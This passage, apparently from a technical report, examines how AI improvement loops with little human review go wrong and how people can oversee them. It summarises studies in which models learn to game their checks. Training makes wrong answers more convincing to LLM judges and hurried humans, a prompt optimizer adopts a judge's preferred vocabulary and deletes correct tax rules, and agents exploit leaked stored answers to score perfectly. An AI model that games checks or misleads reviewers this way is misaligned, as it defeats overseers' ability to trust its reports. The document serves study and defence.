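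Even an official, faithfully translated statement may not be the one that people care about. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down by allowing infinitely fast flow. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that the proof depends on a contrived external force. The official prize problem, written in 2000, allows such a force, but most experts were interested in fluids without one. Three mathematicians then proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without the force. A training loop would still have rightly given the proof full marks, because it settles the prize problem as written.

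The chief architect of Lean predicts in *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* that AI will write Lean code and people will read and audit it. If so, the statements and definitions will be the most valuable parts for people to read, since Lean can check the proofs.

### Finding failures without human notes

Most of the tax assistant's work has no equivalent of a proof checker. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues that checking whether an agent deserves a reward for a long task can be harder than doing the task. A grader may reward work the agent never did if it relies on an inaccurate log, or an outdated fact if it compares answers with saved web pages.

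A closed loop also needs a way to identify why attempts fail. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) presents AdaMAST, which analyzes errors without human notes. A language model reads a sample of an agent system's traces and proposes kinds of failure in three areas: the system as a whole, the role of each agent and the subject matter. It merges duplicates and drops categories that the traces don't support. Four models then independently apply the list to new traces, five at a time. If their average agreement (kappa) is below 0.75, the software revises the list and tries again, for up to five rounds.

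Cemri and colleagues tested whether the results made sense to people, using 117 traces that four software experts had already labelled with a hand-made list of 20 categories. A panel of models labelled the same traces with each list. The panel's agreement with the experts was 0.516 with the hand-made list and 0.682 with AdaMAST's, even though the experts had used the hand-made list. This is a good result, but it measures agreement about broad areas of failure, not specific faults. A list written by a model may also be easier for other models to apply.

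Agreement among the four models shows that they can apply the list consistently, but, as Cemri and colleagues say, it does not show that the list is correct. The evidence that AdaMAST finds real failures comes from the experts' labels, so establishing that it works without people in the loop still required human judgment.

Cemri and colleagues also put the list to use by giving AdaMAST's diagnoses to software that repeatedly rewrites an agent system's code and keeps the versions that score well. With the free-form criticism it usually relies on, the software stopped improving the code after 26 rounds on a set of olympiad problems. With AdaMAST's diagnoses, it was still finding improvements in round 89. On 655 reserved problems, the system built with free-form criticism scored 87.9%, the one built with AdaMAST's diagnoses scored 91.9%, and a third that used a fixed checklist scored 89.5%.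 Each figure comes from a single search, so a repeat could turn out differently. AdaMAST replaced people in diagnosing failures, but identifying which attempts had failed still depended on an answer key.

AdaMAST's labels are more useful for finding possible problems to investigate than for counting failures. In one test on programming tasks, the median successful attempt had three failure labels and the median unsuccessful one had four. When Cemri and colleagues made a model go through the list of failure types item by item before predicting whether a run had succeeded, its accuracy fell because it predicted failure too often. A developer who used AdaMAST on the tax assistant could ask the adviser to read a few traces for each proposed type of failure, which would take far less time than starting from scratch.

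### A loop that ran out of things to fix

Software can also learn from the judgments that people already make in their normal work. Sechdeva's *Closing the Loop* describes a Salesforce system that writes procedures, called skills, for agents. People review each skill before it joins the shared collection, and they kept making the same comments. A weekly job now collects these comments, finds the ones that recur, and edits the instructions of the system that writes the skills. Each edit is limited to five improvements and 100 lines. It must pass tests of whether skills activate at the right time, whether they follow 21 mechanical rules, and whether a judge approves of their content, and then a person reviews it.

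Sechdeva reports that the system "ran out of things to fix" after six cycles. It made changes only in the first cycle, which dealt with basic faults that reviewers pointed out every week, and in the sixth, which made minor edits to reference files. Sechdeva takes this as evidence that the system had converged on the reviewers' standards.

That explanation is possible, and the smaller changes in the sixth cycle support it. But the loop stops when it runs out of repeated comments, which can happen for other reasons. Three of the six cycles ended early because there was too little new material. The job runs only when there are at least 15 newly accepted skills and a person has dealt with its previous edit, so a quiet week or a slow reviewer could stop the loop whether or not the skills were any good. Reviewers might also have grown tired of commenting or never noticed certain faults.

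The seventh cycle provides some evidence against reviewer fatigue. The rules for the header of each skill had changed, and reviewers complained about the outdated guidance in five skills. The job scanned 34 reviews, found ten recurring patterns and made five corrections. The system learned of the problem from the reviewers' comments, although Sechdeva writes that only the system had noticed it. So reviewers still commented on an obvious change, but they might miss subtler faults. To find out, Salesforce could have an expert carefully review 30 skills from before the first cycle and 30 from after the sixth, in random order and without the earlier comments. Far fewer faults in the newer skills would be much better evidence of convergence than a lack of comments.

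People judge the outputs of Salesforce's loop in every cycle, so the loop is not closed. The company wants to add new skills to the collection without human review once its automatic reviewer is reliable enough. But that reviewer also learns from people's reactions to its comments. If people stopped reviewing skills, both systems would lose their source of corrections. Human complaints would also fall to zero, so the loop would look perfect by the measure Sechdeva uses.

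### Standards that nobody has written down

Verheyden (2026), in *AI is eating the AI engineering loop*, agrees that agents can now carry out nearly every step of an improvement loop. They can read traces, build test sets, try out changes and open a request to deploy the best one. Verheyden argues that developers should still not hand over the whole loop, because their idea of good behaviour is partly unwritten and keeps changing. An agent can optimize only the part that someone has recorded, so in Verheyden's view the resulting system behaves roughly as intended but falls short in ways that users notice. Verheyden therefore recommends that developers keep reading a regular sample of traces and let agents do most of the rest.

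Verheyden works for Langfuse, which sells software for reviewing traces and benefits if developers keep reviewing them. The article offers little evidence beyond the company's own experience, which includes a case where an agent optimized one of Langfuse's skills towards an incomplete target. But Chen and colleagues, who have no such product to sell, reach a similar conclusion. They point out that stronger checks help a system meet a goal but not choose what is worth evaluating.

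The best reply is that people can supply their standards without judging outputs while the loop runs. A team could write down its criteria, let the loop run for a month, read a sample of the results and revise the criteria before the next run. Some standards also need no personal judgment. The law sets the filing threshold, so a check against the current figure can run unattended until the law changes.

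This reply seems right, but it still requires somebody to read outputs between runs, because reviewers often discover what they want only when they see examples, as the research on criteria drift found. Somebody also has to notice when the standards have changed. The adviser can put a new tax year in a calendar, but will probably learn that users expect something different from an explanation only by reading conversations. The practical disagreement is therefore mostly about how long a loop should run before a person looks at its results. The interval can be longer when the check is exact and the goal is stable, and should be shorter when a judge is grading something like tone.

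## How loops without people go wrong

The longer a loop runs before anyone looks at its results, the more it depends on its score. If the score is wrong in a consistent direction, every round of training or editing pushes the system further that way. Raising a score without getting better at the task it is meant to measure is called reward hacking. The model doesn't have to intend this, because an optimizer keeps whatever scores well, including outputs that score well by mistake.

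### Judges that reward plausible answers

A judge with no reference answer can only assess whether an answer looks right. Some wrong answers look right, and training on the judge's verdicts makes them more common. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured the size of this effect in a small model, Qwen3-4B. The model made several attempts at each of the school arithmetic problems selected from GSM8K and judged its own answers. Training then made the accepted attempts more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Zhou also compared the answers with the known solutions, but did not use the results for judging or training.

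By the end of training, the judge accepted 94% of the model's answers to 1,319 test questions, up from 72%, but the share of correct answers went from 20.9% to 20.2%. These are averages over three runs, which all showed the same pattern. The wrong answers the judge accepted were tidy, slightly shorter than before, and contained arithmetic errors. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and changed nothing else, the judge's acceptance rate barely moved and accuracy rose by about 3 points, which shows that the problem came from the judge's verdicts rather than the training method.

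The new mistakes also fooled judges that had played no part in the training. These are the results for the mildest of the three runs:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all agreeing | 44% | 55% |

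Training on the panel's unanimous verdict raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. This fits Kohli's finding that judges from different companies share many of their mistakes.

There is a limit to how misleading the judge's score can become. In the notation of the correction formula, θ is the true accuracy, s the judge's sensitivity and a its false-positive rate. The judge's score exceeds the true accuracy by

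a(1 − θ) − θ(1 − s).

Since a cannot be more than 1, this gap cannot be larger than 1 − θ, the model's error rate.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, reasoning suppressed | 21% | 79 points | 74 points |
| 8B model, reasoning suppressed | 32% | 68 points | 62 points |
| 4B model, reasoning allowed | 84% | 16 points | 9 points |
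| 4B model, factual questions | 89% | 11 points | −4 points |

The limit follows from arithmetic and applies to any judge. Zhou's experiments provide evidence that training can push the gap close to that limit. They also suggest that the danger is greatest on tasks the model usually gets wrong, which are often the tasks a developer most wants to improve.

The tax assistant is right 82% of the time, so its judge can overstate its accuracy by at most 18 points. Suppose the developer trains the assistant on the judge's verdicts, and the judge starts accepting 90% of wrong answers instead of 40%, while accuracy stays the same. The judge's score would rise from 85% to 94%. Correcting that score with the judge's old error rates would give 98%.

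The warning sign is a judge's score that rises while an independent check does not. The adviser could read a random sample of the answers the judge accepts. In this example, 17% of them would be wrong, up from 8% before training. Superficial signs such as answer length are less dependable. Qwen's accepted mistakes became shorter, but when Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, the answers grew longer in the runs where the judge's score became inflated. The inflation appeared in only three of the five Gemma runs, so one run without it doesn't show that a set-up is safe.

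Telling the judge to work out the answer for itself helped little, and it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. Requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing cut this to 1.2%, on a subset of 128 questions. The judge could see the model's answer in both cases. Seeing that answer probably biases the judge's working towards it, as happened to GPT-4 in Zheng and colleagues' test. A judge that reaches its own answer independently accepts a wrong one only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here.

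Zhou then used a stricter judge as the training reward, one that solved each problem before seeing the model's answer. This judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

The result has other limits. The models were small, and the main experiment suppressed the answering model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. The judge could solve 93% of the problems on its own, so a developer could have used its answers as an answer key. The remedy will probably work less well when the judge and the model are equally good and make the same mistakes. On programming problems, writing a solution first made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. The method also needs a final answer that software can compare, which rules out essays and most advice.

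For open-ended work, a developer can at least make the judge give its reasons before its score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. It gave a 4 to a library that contained live passwords and silently discarded errors, and it praised the error handling as defensive. Rewriting the judge's criteria four times brought no improvement. Moving the score after the reasons raised exact agreement with the reference ratings from 43% to 52%. The difference was only five of 54 repositories in a single run, so the evidence is weak, but the change takes very little effort to try.

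### Votes that entrench a mistake

A loop can also run without a reference answer by treating the model's most common answer as correct. In the earlier fraction example, five of the eight attempts gave the same wrong answer, 7. Group relative policy optimization would give each of those five a score of about +0.77 and each of the other three, including the two correct ones, about −1.29. The model would then be more likely to answer 7, and the next majority for 7 would be larger. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle and finds that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder.

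Sampling more attempts for a majority vote helps only when the correct answer is the model's most common one. Suppose the model answers correctly 45% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. A vote among nine attempts picks the wrong answer 62% of the time, a vote among 101 picks it 84% of the time, and a vote among 1,001 almost always does. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mathematically separates two sources of error. The error from sampling too few attempts shrinks exponentially as attempts are added, but the error that arises when the most common answer is wrong remains. Without outside information, the developer generally cannot tell whether the most common answer is wrong.

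Even so, training on votes often works. Wang and colleagues tried an existing version of the method on five small models and six sets of questions. It raised the score in 23 of the 30 combinations, lowered it in four, and made training collapse in three. In the worst measured fall, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on mathematics questions dropped from 39.5% to 10.9%. The team's own method, which updates more cautiously when the vote is close, raised the same model's score to 45.3%, so wrong majorities probably don't explain the whole fall.

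These models trained on the same questions they were tested on. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested on new questions in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* and had less success. Only models with extra mathematical training improved. One general model improved at first, then collapsed after 500 training steps as it converged on a single answer that guaranteed agreement.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) makes the best case for votes. Each training step adds up adjustments to the same weights from hundreds of questions. A question's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore does little damage unless many other wrong labels push in the same direction.

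To test this, they corrupted the correct labels in two ways and compared the resulting updates with the update from the correct labels. In the table, 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and a negative number means the corrupted labels push the model away from the correct update.

| Share of labels changed | Changed at random | Changed by a rule based on length |
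|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The values slightly above 1 are sampling error. Random mistakes, like those of the reviewer who misjudged a random 20% of attempts, only made the updates smaller. When the same number of mistakes followed one rule, they eventually reversed the direction of the updates. Majority votes scored 0.997, so their mistakes behaved like random ones.

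Wilson and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 20 steps. Training on votes raised its accuracy on a single attempt by 24 points, and training on true answers raised it by 26. But the accuracy of its majority answer over 64 attempts rose only from 75% to 77% with votes, compared with 85% with true answers. Training on votes seems mainly to have taught the model to give its most common answer more often. Even in these short runs, the errors from successive steps were adding up slightly faster than they would by chance.

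The studies may therefore disagree less than they seem to. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that scores rose and then fell under every method they tried that drew its reward from the model itself. When the fall began depended mostly on how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy at the start. Scores did not collapse when the model trained on small sets of questions. That result is hard to reconcile with Wilson and colleagues' suspicion that errors build up when a model keeps returning to the same questions, so developers have no dependable rule for how long they can safely run such a loop.

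People running these loops can watch for agreement that rises faster than accuracy. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that attempts at a set of competition problems agreed more and more without becoming more accurate. In Wilson and colleagues' run, the gap between agreement and accuracy grew from 9 to 15 points when the model trained on votes, but stayed between 9 and 10 when it trained on true answers. Measuring this gap requires some questions with known answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that scores roughly doubled before some runs collapsed, and suggests stopping training at the right time. Choosing that time also requires some questions with known answers.

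*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes withholding the reward from every answer when the vote is close. This removes doubtful labels but leaves the confident wrong ones, which entrench mistakes the most. *Tool Verification* checks answers with a tool and gives verified ones more weight. This is more promising for confident errors because the tool brings in evidence from outside the model. Rahman and colleagues had some success with preparing the model through further training on mathematical text and worked solutions, after which a Llama model that had previously failed to learn from votes improved.

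A model that agrees with itself may still be unreliable in other settings. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something with a stated property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then to judge whether it had that property. The models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more mistakes from a set of physician-confirmed medical errors. The sample is small, and the relationship disappeared when the researchers compared concepts within the same model. The result is still a reason not to rely on consistent self-reviews when choosing a model for an unattended loop.

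### Scores that part from the task

Raising any score that stands in for a task can eventually make performance on the task worse. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites 2023 work by Gao and colleagues in which training kept raising a reward model's scores while an independent measure of quality declined. Wahi argues that selecting among outputs and editing prompts can cause the same problem, even though neither changes the model's weights.

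The more attempts a judge chooses from, the more likely they are to include a wrong answer that it rates highly, which it will then tend to pick. If 1% of a model's answers are of this kind, the chance of getting at least one is 1% with a single attempt, 15% with 16 attempts and 63% with 100. Zhou saw this effect on programming problems. With one attempt per problem, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 points higher than the share of programs that passed their tests. When the judge chose from 16 attempts, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed rose only from 27% to 29%.

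Choosing among a model's n attempts can make any particular answer at most n times more likely. Training has no such fixed limit, so it can make a very rare mistake common. Editing the prompt falls somewhere between the two, because people can easily read and reverse an edit, but even a short one may change behaviour a great deal and affects every later answer.

In one of Wahi's contract-review systems, an optimizer rewrote the prompt so that the agent's explanations used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The judge then accepted 80% of the explanations, up from 23%, but the agent got no better at finding faults in contracts. *Optimizing the Score* relies on this example from Wahi's other paper and reports no new experiments on language models, so the two papers don't provide independent evidence.

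In another case the loop made the agent worse. Software that turned reviewers' comments into labels had marked some faulty contracts as acceptable. When the agent correctly reported missing tax clauses, the judge counted the reports as mistakes, so the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the prompt. A person who read that edit would probably have questioned it at once.

Errors in a score do harm when they favour some answers over others and the optimizer can find the favoured answers. If a judge gave every answer five points too many, it would overstate quality but still rank the answers correctly, so optimizing for its score would do no harm. Limiting how far a model may drift from its starting point is only a partial defence, because some wrongly favoured answers may be close to that point.

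Reserved questions don't solve the problem on their own, because if the same judge grades both the reserved and the training questions, it will inflate both scores. Zhou's 74-point gap appeared on questions that the model had never trained on. A developer therefore needs a second measure that the loop doesn't optimize, such as human labels or a mechanical check, and should stop or reverse the changes when the two measures diverge. The second measure must also stay independent of repairs to the judge. Yang and colleagues warn that models and evaluators can adapt to each other while performance by independent standards stays flat or declines.

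### Failures that no test covers

A test suite built from past failures can show whether those failures have returned, but it can miss new ones. Suppose the tax assistant passes all 18 tests based on the adviser's notes, and a new version starts giving bad advice to people who have just divorced. If no test mentions divorce, the score stays at 100%.

The software around the tests can also fail unexpectedly. In an early version of the system that rated code, the optimizer replaced the judge's list of criteria with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving ratings in the expected form, and the software silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. Those 3s happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real scores, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop promoted the broken prompt. According to Wahi, only a human audit caught the failure.

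Wahi responded by using mechanical checks whose rejections the judge cannot overrule. One model diagnoses failures, another drafts a change to the prompt, and a third judges the draft, but none of them can apply it. Before the judge sees the draft, software checks that it makes only a few edits, adds few examples, contains no instructions to open files or run commands, and leaves the required output format intact. The software applies a draft that passes both the checks and the judge's review, reruns the tests, and reverses the change if the pass rate falls.

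Over about 50 rounds on ten sets of tests, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals. In six of them, the judge had approved a change that lowered the score, in one case from 89% to 33%. This is good evidence against letting a judge approve changes by reading them, since the judge could not predict their effects. Three of the other rejected changes would have added instructions for the agent to use files or commands.

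The remaining four are less convincing. Two were changes that contained too many examples, but the drafting model's instructions allowed more than the software did. The third was the placeholder, which a person had caught, by Wahi's own account. In the fourth, agents found stored answers from earlier runs and scored 100% on 47 contract cases, while the same instructions scored 68% without those files. The perfect score looked suspicious because the agents could pass one faulty test only by reporting a harmless full stop as a serious violation, which no honest reading of the contract would support.

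Wahi now plants impossible tests like this so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. These tests can expose a leaked answer key even if nobody knows how it leaked. The other checks on drafts catch only problems that somebody thought to write down, and Wahi acknowledges that a harmful instruction in unfamiliar wording could pass.

The evidence for these checks is one engineer's account of one system. All the models came from a single family, the pass rates came from single runs, and most sets had fewer than 20 cases. A model supplied the reference labels for 39 of the 54 code repositories. Wahi didn't run the same loop without the checks, so it is uncertain how many bad changes they prevented. Still, most of the checks cost almost nothing to run, and rerunning the tests after a change is sensible in any loop.

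## Deciding what people review, and with what help

In Wahi's system, a person caught the broken prompt that the software had promoted. But people also miss mistakes, and they cannot read everything. A team has to choose which outputs its reviewers read and what information to show with each one, and good choices depend on the kinds of mistakes reviewers make.

### How reviewers go wrong

A fluent explanation can persuade people even when its source has repeatedly been wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had undergraduates answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with GPT-4.5. For one group, the model argued for the wrong answer in the first four conversations, and the students saw the right answer after each. In the fifth, the model argued against whatever the student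 had first answered, and 61% of the students switched. They had been unsure of that question, so about 40% would have switched by chance. Among students who had the same wrong model but never saw the right answers, 89% switched, almost the same as for a model that had been right every time.

People held on to firm beliefs more often. In a later experiment, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The model with the bad record still persuaded 21% of the students who had seen the right answers and 48% of those who had not. The model had been told to persuade the students, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often a model would mislead a tax adviser reading drafts. The effect of feedback is more likely to apply there. The students trusted the model from the start and relied on it less only when they found out it was wrong, and reviewers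 often never find out.

Experts can also miss errors in a judge's verdicts. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) had 12 people with teaching experience rate 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, first alone and then with a judge's scores and reasons in front of them. The researchers had planted 26 errors in the judge's scores by moving each one at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the sound ones. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

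The experts rarely changed their own ratings, revising 21% of them when the judge's score was a planted error and 17% when it was sound. Experts were often right to keep their ratings when the judge was wrong, since they had formed them independently. The low figure for sound scores is harder to interpret, because some experts had nothing to correct while others may have passed up good advice.

The experts also disagreed with each other. Before they saw the judge's scores, their agreement was 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In at least one case, they all missed an error that the judge detected. A video on cell division put DNA replication in the wrong phase, and all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct.

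Reviewers' explanations of their choices can be unreliable too. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online annotators to choose the better of two answers and then justify the choice on a separate page. Four times per annotator, that page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. Annotators did not object in 91% of these cases, and many praised the answer they had rejected. The page showed only one answer, so poor memory probably explains part of this. A team that wants to learn from reviewers' reasons should collect them with the verdict, while both answers are still on screen.

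### Training on people's approval

Training on people's approval can reward convincing mistakes, just as training on a judge's verdicts can. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with 7-billion-parameter models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. People had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program. Training barely made the models more accurate, but people then accepted 65–70% of the wrong answers about passages, up from 41–47%, and their acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18 percentage points.

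Later work has weakened this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the training software cut the passages so short that more than 85% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model never saw the passages. After they repaired one of the three set-ups and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, but they did not repeat the tests with people. In a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues stand by their claim and argue that hurried reviewers cannot check a long passage either. The original study is therefore reasonable evidence about training where the grader cannot check the truth, but weak evidence about ordinary training on human feedback.

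In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of answers with an evaluator's top rating to over 80%, while misleading language became more common. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), rewarding a model only for changing a listener's beliefs more than doubled the number of claims it made up. The listener appears to have been simulated, so the result does not show how many of those claims a human reviewer would have believed.

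### Giving people the uncertain cases

People can improve on an automatic judge that is more accurate than they are if they review the cases where it does badly. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. The task was to decide whether each sentence was factually accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled every sentence, and the study used their majority verdict as the correct answer.

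The judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to check facts. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. The judge's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict, so it ranged from 50% to 100%.

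The raters were 475 people recruited online who had no special training in fact-checking. Each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average. In the routed versions below, people decided the 280 sentences where the judge's confidence was 62% or less, and the judge decided the rest.

| Who decided | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
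| The judge | 87.7% |
| The judge, with people taking the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the evidence the judge had found | 91.3% |

The gain from routing is the share of cases that people take, multiplied by how much more accurate they are than the judge on those cases. On the 280 sentences, the judge was right 60.5% of the time and the majority of raters 71.3%, a difference of 10.8 points. People took 14.6% of cases, so the gain was about 1.6 points. When the raters could see the evidence, the majority was right 84.5% of the time, and the gain rose to about 3.5 points.

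This depended on pooling several ratings, since single raters who saw the evidence were right only 75.1% of the time on the same sentences. At the pace the researchers recorded, about five ratings for each of the 280 sentences would take roughly 100 hours. Having people rate all 1,918 without the judge took about four times as long and was less accurate.

Routing did not correct the judge's confident mistakes. The judge was wrong on about 236 sentences. About 111 of these were among the 280 that people checked, and the other 125 were among the 1,638 that nobody checked. Even perfect raters would therefore have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%. In the best version, nobody had seen about three-quarters of the remaining errors.

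The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which tends to make the result look better than it should. A range of cut-offs below 74% also beat the judge alone, so the benefit did not depend on that exact value. But a cut-off can fail badly on new data. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested cheap judges that passed uncertain cases to a stronger model. On one benchmark, the researchers set the cut-off using 78 examples that happened to be easier than the rest. The cheap judge then sent only 16% of cases to the stronger model, and accuracy was 17 points below the stronger model's.

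### What to show the reviewer

Jain and colleagues also compared ten ways of presenting the uncertain cases, each with a separate group of about 72 people. One group had no help. The others saw different parts of the judge's output, or two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. Accuracy clearly rose only when people saw the search results and selected quotations without the judge's reasoning or verdict.

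| What raters saw | Accuracy when the judge was right | Accuracy when the judge was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict did best when the judge was right and worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. They over-relied on the judge, giving up their own correct judgments because its verdict differed.

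The verdict probably had this effect because it gave raters a finished argument they could accept without deciding for themselves whether the quotations supported the sentence. Raters who saw only the quotations still had to make that decision. The judge's conclusions were also unusually bad here, because routing had selected the cases that were hardest for it. The evidence it quoted could still be useful when its conclusion was wrong.

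Suppose p is the share of reviewed cases where the judge is right. If people react as they did in this study, the table implies an accuracy of 64 + 15.3p when reviewers see only the evidence and 45 + 41p when they see the full output. The judge alone scores 100p. Showing one reviewer the full output is therefore the best choice only when p is between about 0.74 and 0.76. Below that range, showing only the evidence gives higher accuracy than showing the full output, and above it the judge alone is more accurate. These are estimates from one task, and pooling several reviewers would change them.

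Other attempts to prevent over-reliance did not work well. Showing people two opposing arguments avoided it, but accuracy was no better than without help, perhaps because there was so much text that people ignored both. Offering raters double their hourly pay for at least 80% accuracy did not significantly improve their overall accuracy or reduce over-reliance. Showing the judge's confidence did not fix the problem either. Showing a verdict without reasons caused a smaller drop that was not statistically significant, but this is too little evidence to call it safe.

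### Why the help stopped helping

Jain and colleagues ran a third round with the same pool of raters, who by then had practised on this task and similar ones. Without help, single raters were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%, and on 74.1% of the 280 uncertain ones, up from 67.3%.

Seeing the evidence no longer made a significant difference, probably because practised raters had become good enough at searching to find much of it themselves. Seeing everything, including the judge's confidence, now lowered raters' accuracy on the uncertain sentences to 70.0%. The judge had not improved as the raters had, so deferring to it could reduce their accuracy more than before.

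With these raters, routing reached 90.3% on the full set without help and 90.5% with evidence. This casts some doubt on how much of the earlier rise from 89.3% to 91.3% came from the evidence. The 89.3% came from beginners, but the researchers had opened the experiment that reached 91.3% to people from previous rounds. The separate comparison of ten groups better supports the claim that the quotations helped inexperienced raters.

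Results on other tasks are less encouraging. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people across eight datasets. With help, people corrected fewer of the AI's errors, even when their overall accuracy rose. Combining human and AI verdicts improved little, on average, on the better of the two alone. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's top two answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. Seeing both answers raised accuracy by 17 points when the model was right and had no significant effect when it was wrong.

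In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), AI recommendations clearly helped reviewers check whether court cases met a list of legal requirements. Unaided reviewers were less accurate than the AI on every requirement. With its recommendations, they became more accurate and caught most of its mistakes, though they also accepted some they would otherwise have avoided. Following the AI usually helps when it is right much more often than the reviewer, as it was in this study, but routing deliberately sends people the cases where the AI is least likely to have that advantage.

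### Dividing up a reviewer's week

Suppose the tax adviser can read 100 answers a week. The developer might divide them like this.

| Answers | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Least certain | 40 | Correct mistakes where people are most likely to help |
| Highest stakes | 20 | Prevent the most expensive mistakes |
| Random sample of the rest | 30 | Find confident mistakes |
| Planted errors | 10 | Measure how many mistakes the adviser catches |

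The numbers are only a starting point. A team with little idea of how its judge fails should spend more on the random sample.

The developer can find uncertain cases by running the judge several times, as Jain and colleagues did, or by comparing different models. In *A Case Study of Scalable Content Annotation*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) had three models classify code and sent people the cases where the models disagreed or lacked confidence. This worked well when the categories were fixed in advance, but when the models had to invent them, people had to review 67% of cases. The answers that the models agreed on and people didn't review were right 83.6% of the time, compared with 96% for those that people reviewed.

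Developers need to test whichever signal they use on the kind of answer the judge will grade. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, used a cheap judge's confidence to decide when to call a stronger one. On 1,610 new pairs of answers, this was 0.9 points more accurate than using GPT-6 for everything, at 41% of the cost. It worked less well when a stylish answer was paired with a better one, and on prose without a reference answer. Reviewers might also want help in those cases. *To Jev or Not to Jev* adds that a weak first judge has to send most of its cases to the stronger one, which saves little money.

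Uncertainty alone is a poor guide to which answers to review. An answer with a 40% chance of being wrong and a possible penalty of 50 has an expected loss of 20, while one with a 5% chance of being wrong and a possible penalty of 2,000 has an expected loss of 100. The adviser should read the second one first if they are equally likely to spot a mistake in either. None of these studies tested routing by stakes, so the argument for it is based on this arithmetic. The developer should estimate the stakes from facts such as the amount of tax involved, because a judge that gets a case wrong may also get its seriousness wrong.

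### Checking the confident answers

The tax assistant's most common failure shows why the random sample matters. A judge that has only last year's guidance may accept the 12,000 threshold every time it runs. Its confidence would then be 100%, so routing by uncertainty would never send the answer to the adviser.

By reading a random sample of 30 confident answers a week, the adviser will soon find the common mistakes. If 8% are wrong, roughly the rate in Jain and colleagues' study, the sample will contain two or three wrong answers a week. Rarer mistakes take longer to find, and the adviser would need about ten weeks to have a 95% chance of reading one that affects 1% of confident answers. The developer can also use these labels to estimate overall accuracy, weighting groups of different confidence as Choi and colleagues did.

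Random selection protects that estimate even when all the judges are wrong on the same cases. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a method that combines judges' verdicts with random human audits. The researchers made all the judges err on the same 8% of cases, and the method's guarantees still held because they depend on the random audits, not the judges' accuracy. Bad judges only increase the number of human labels the method needs.

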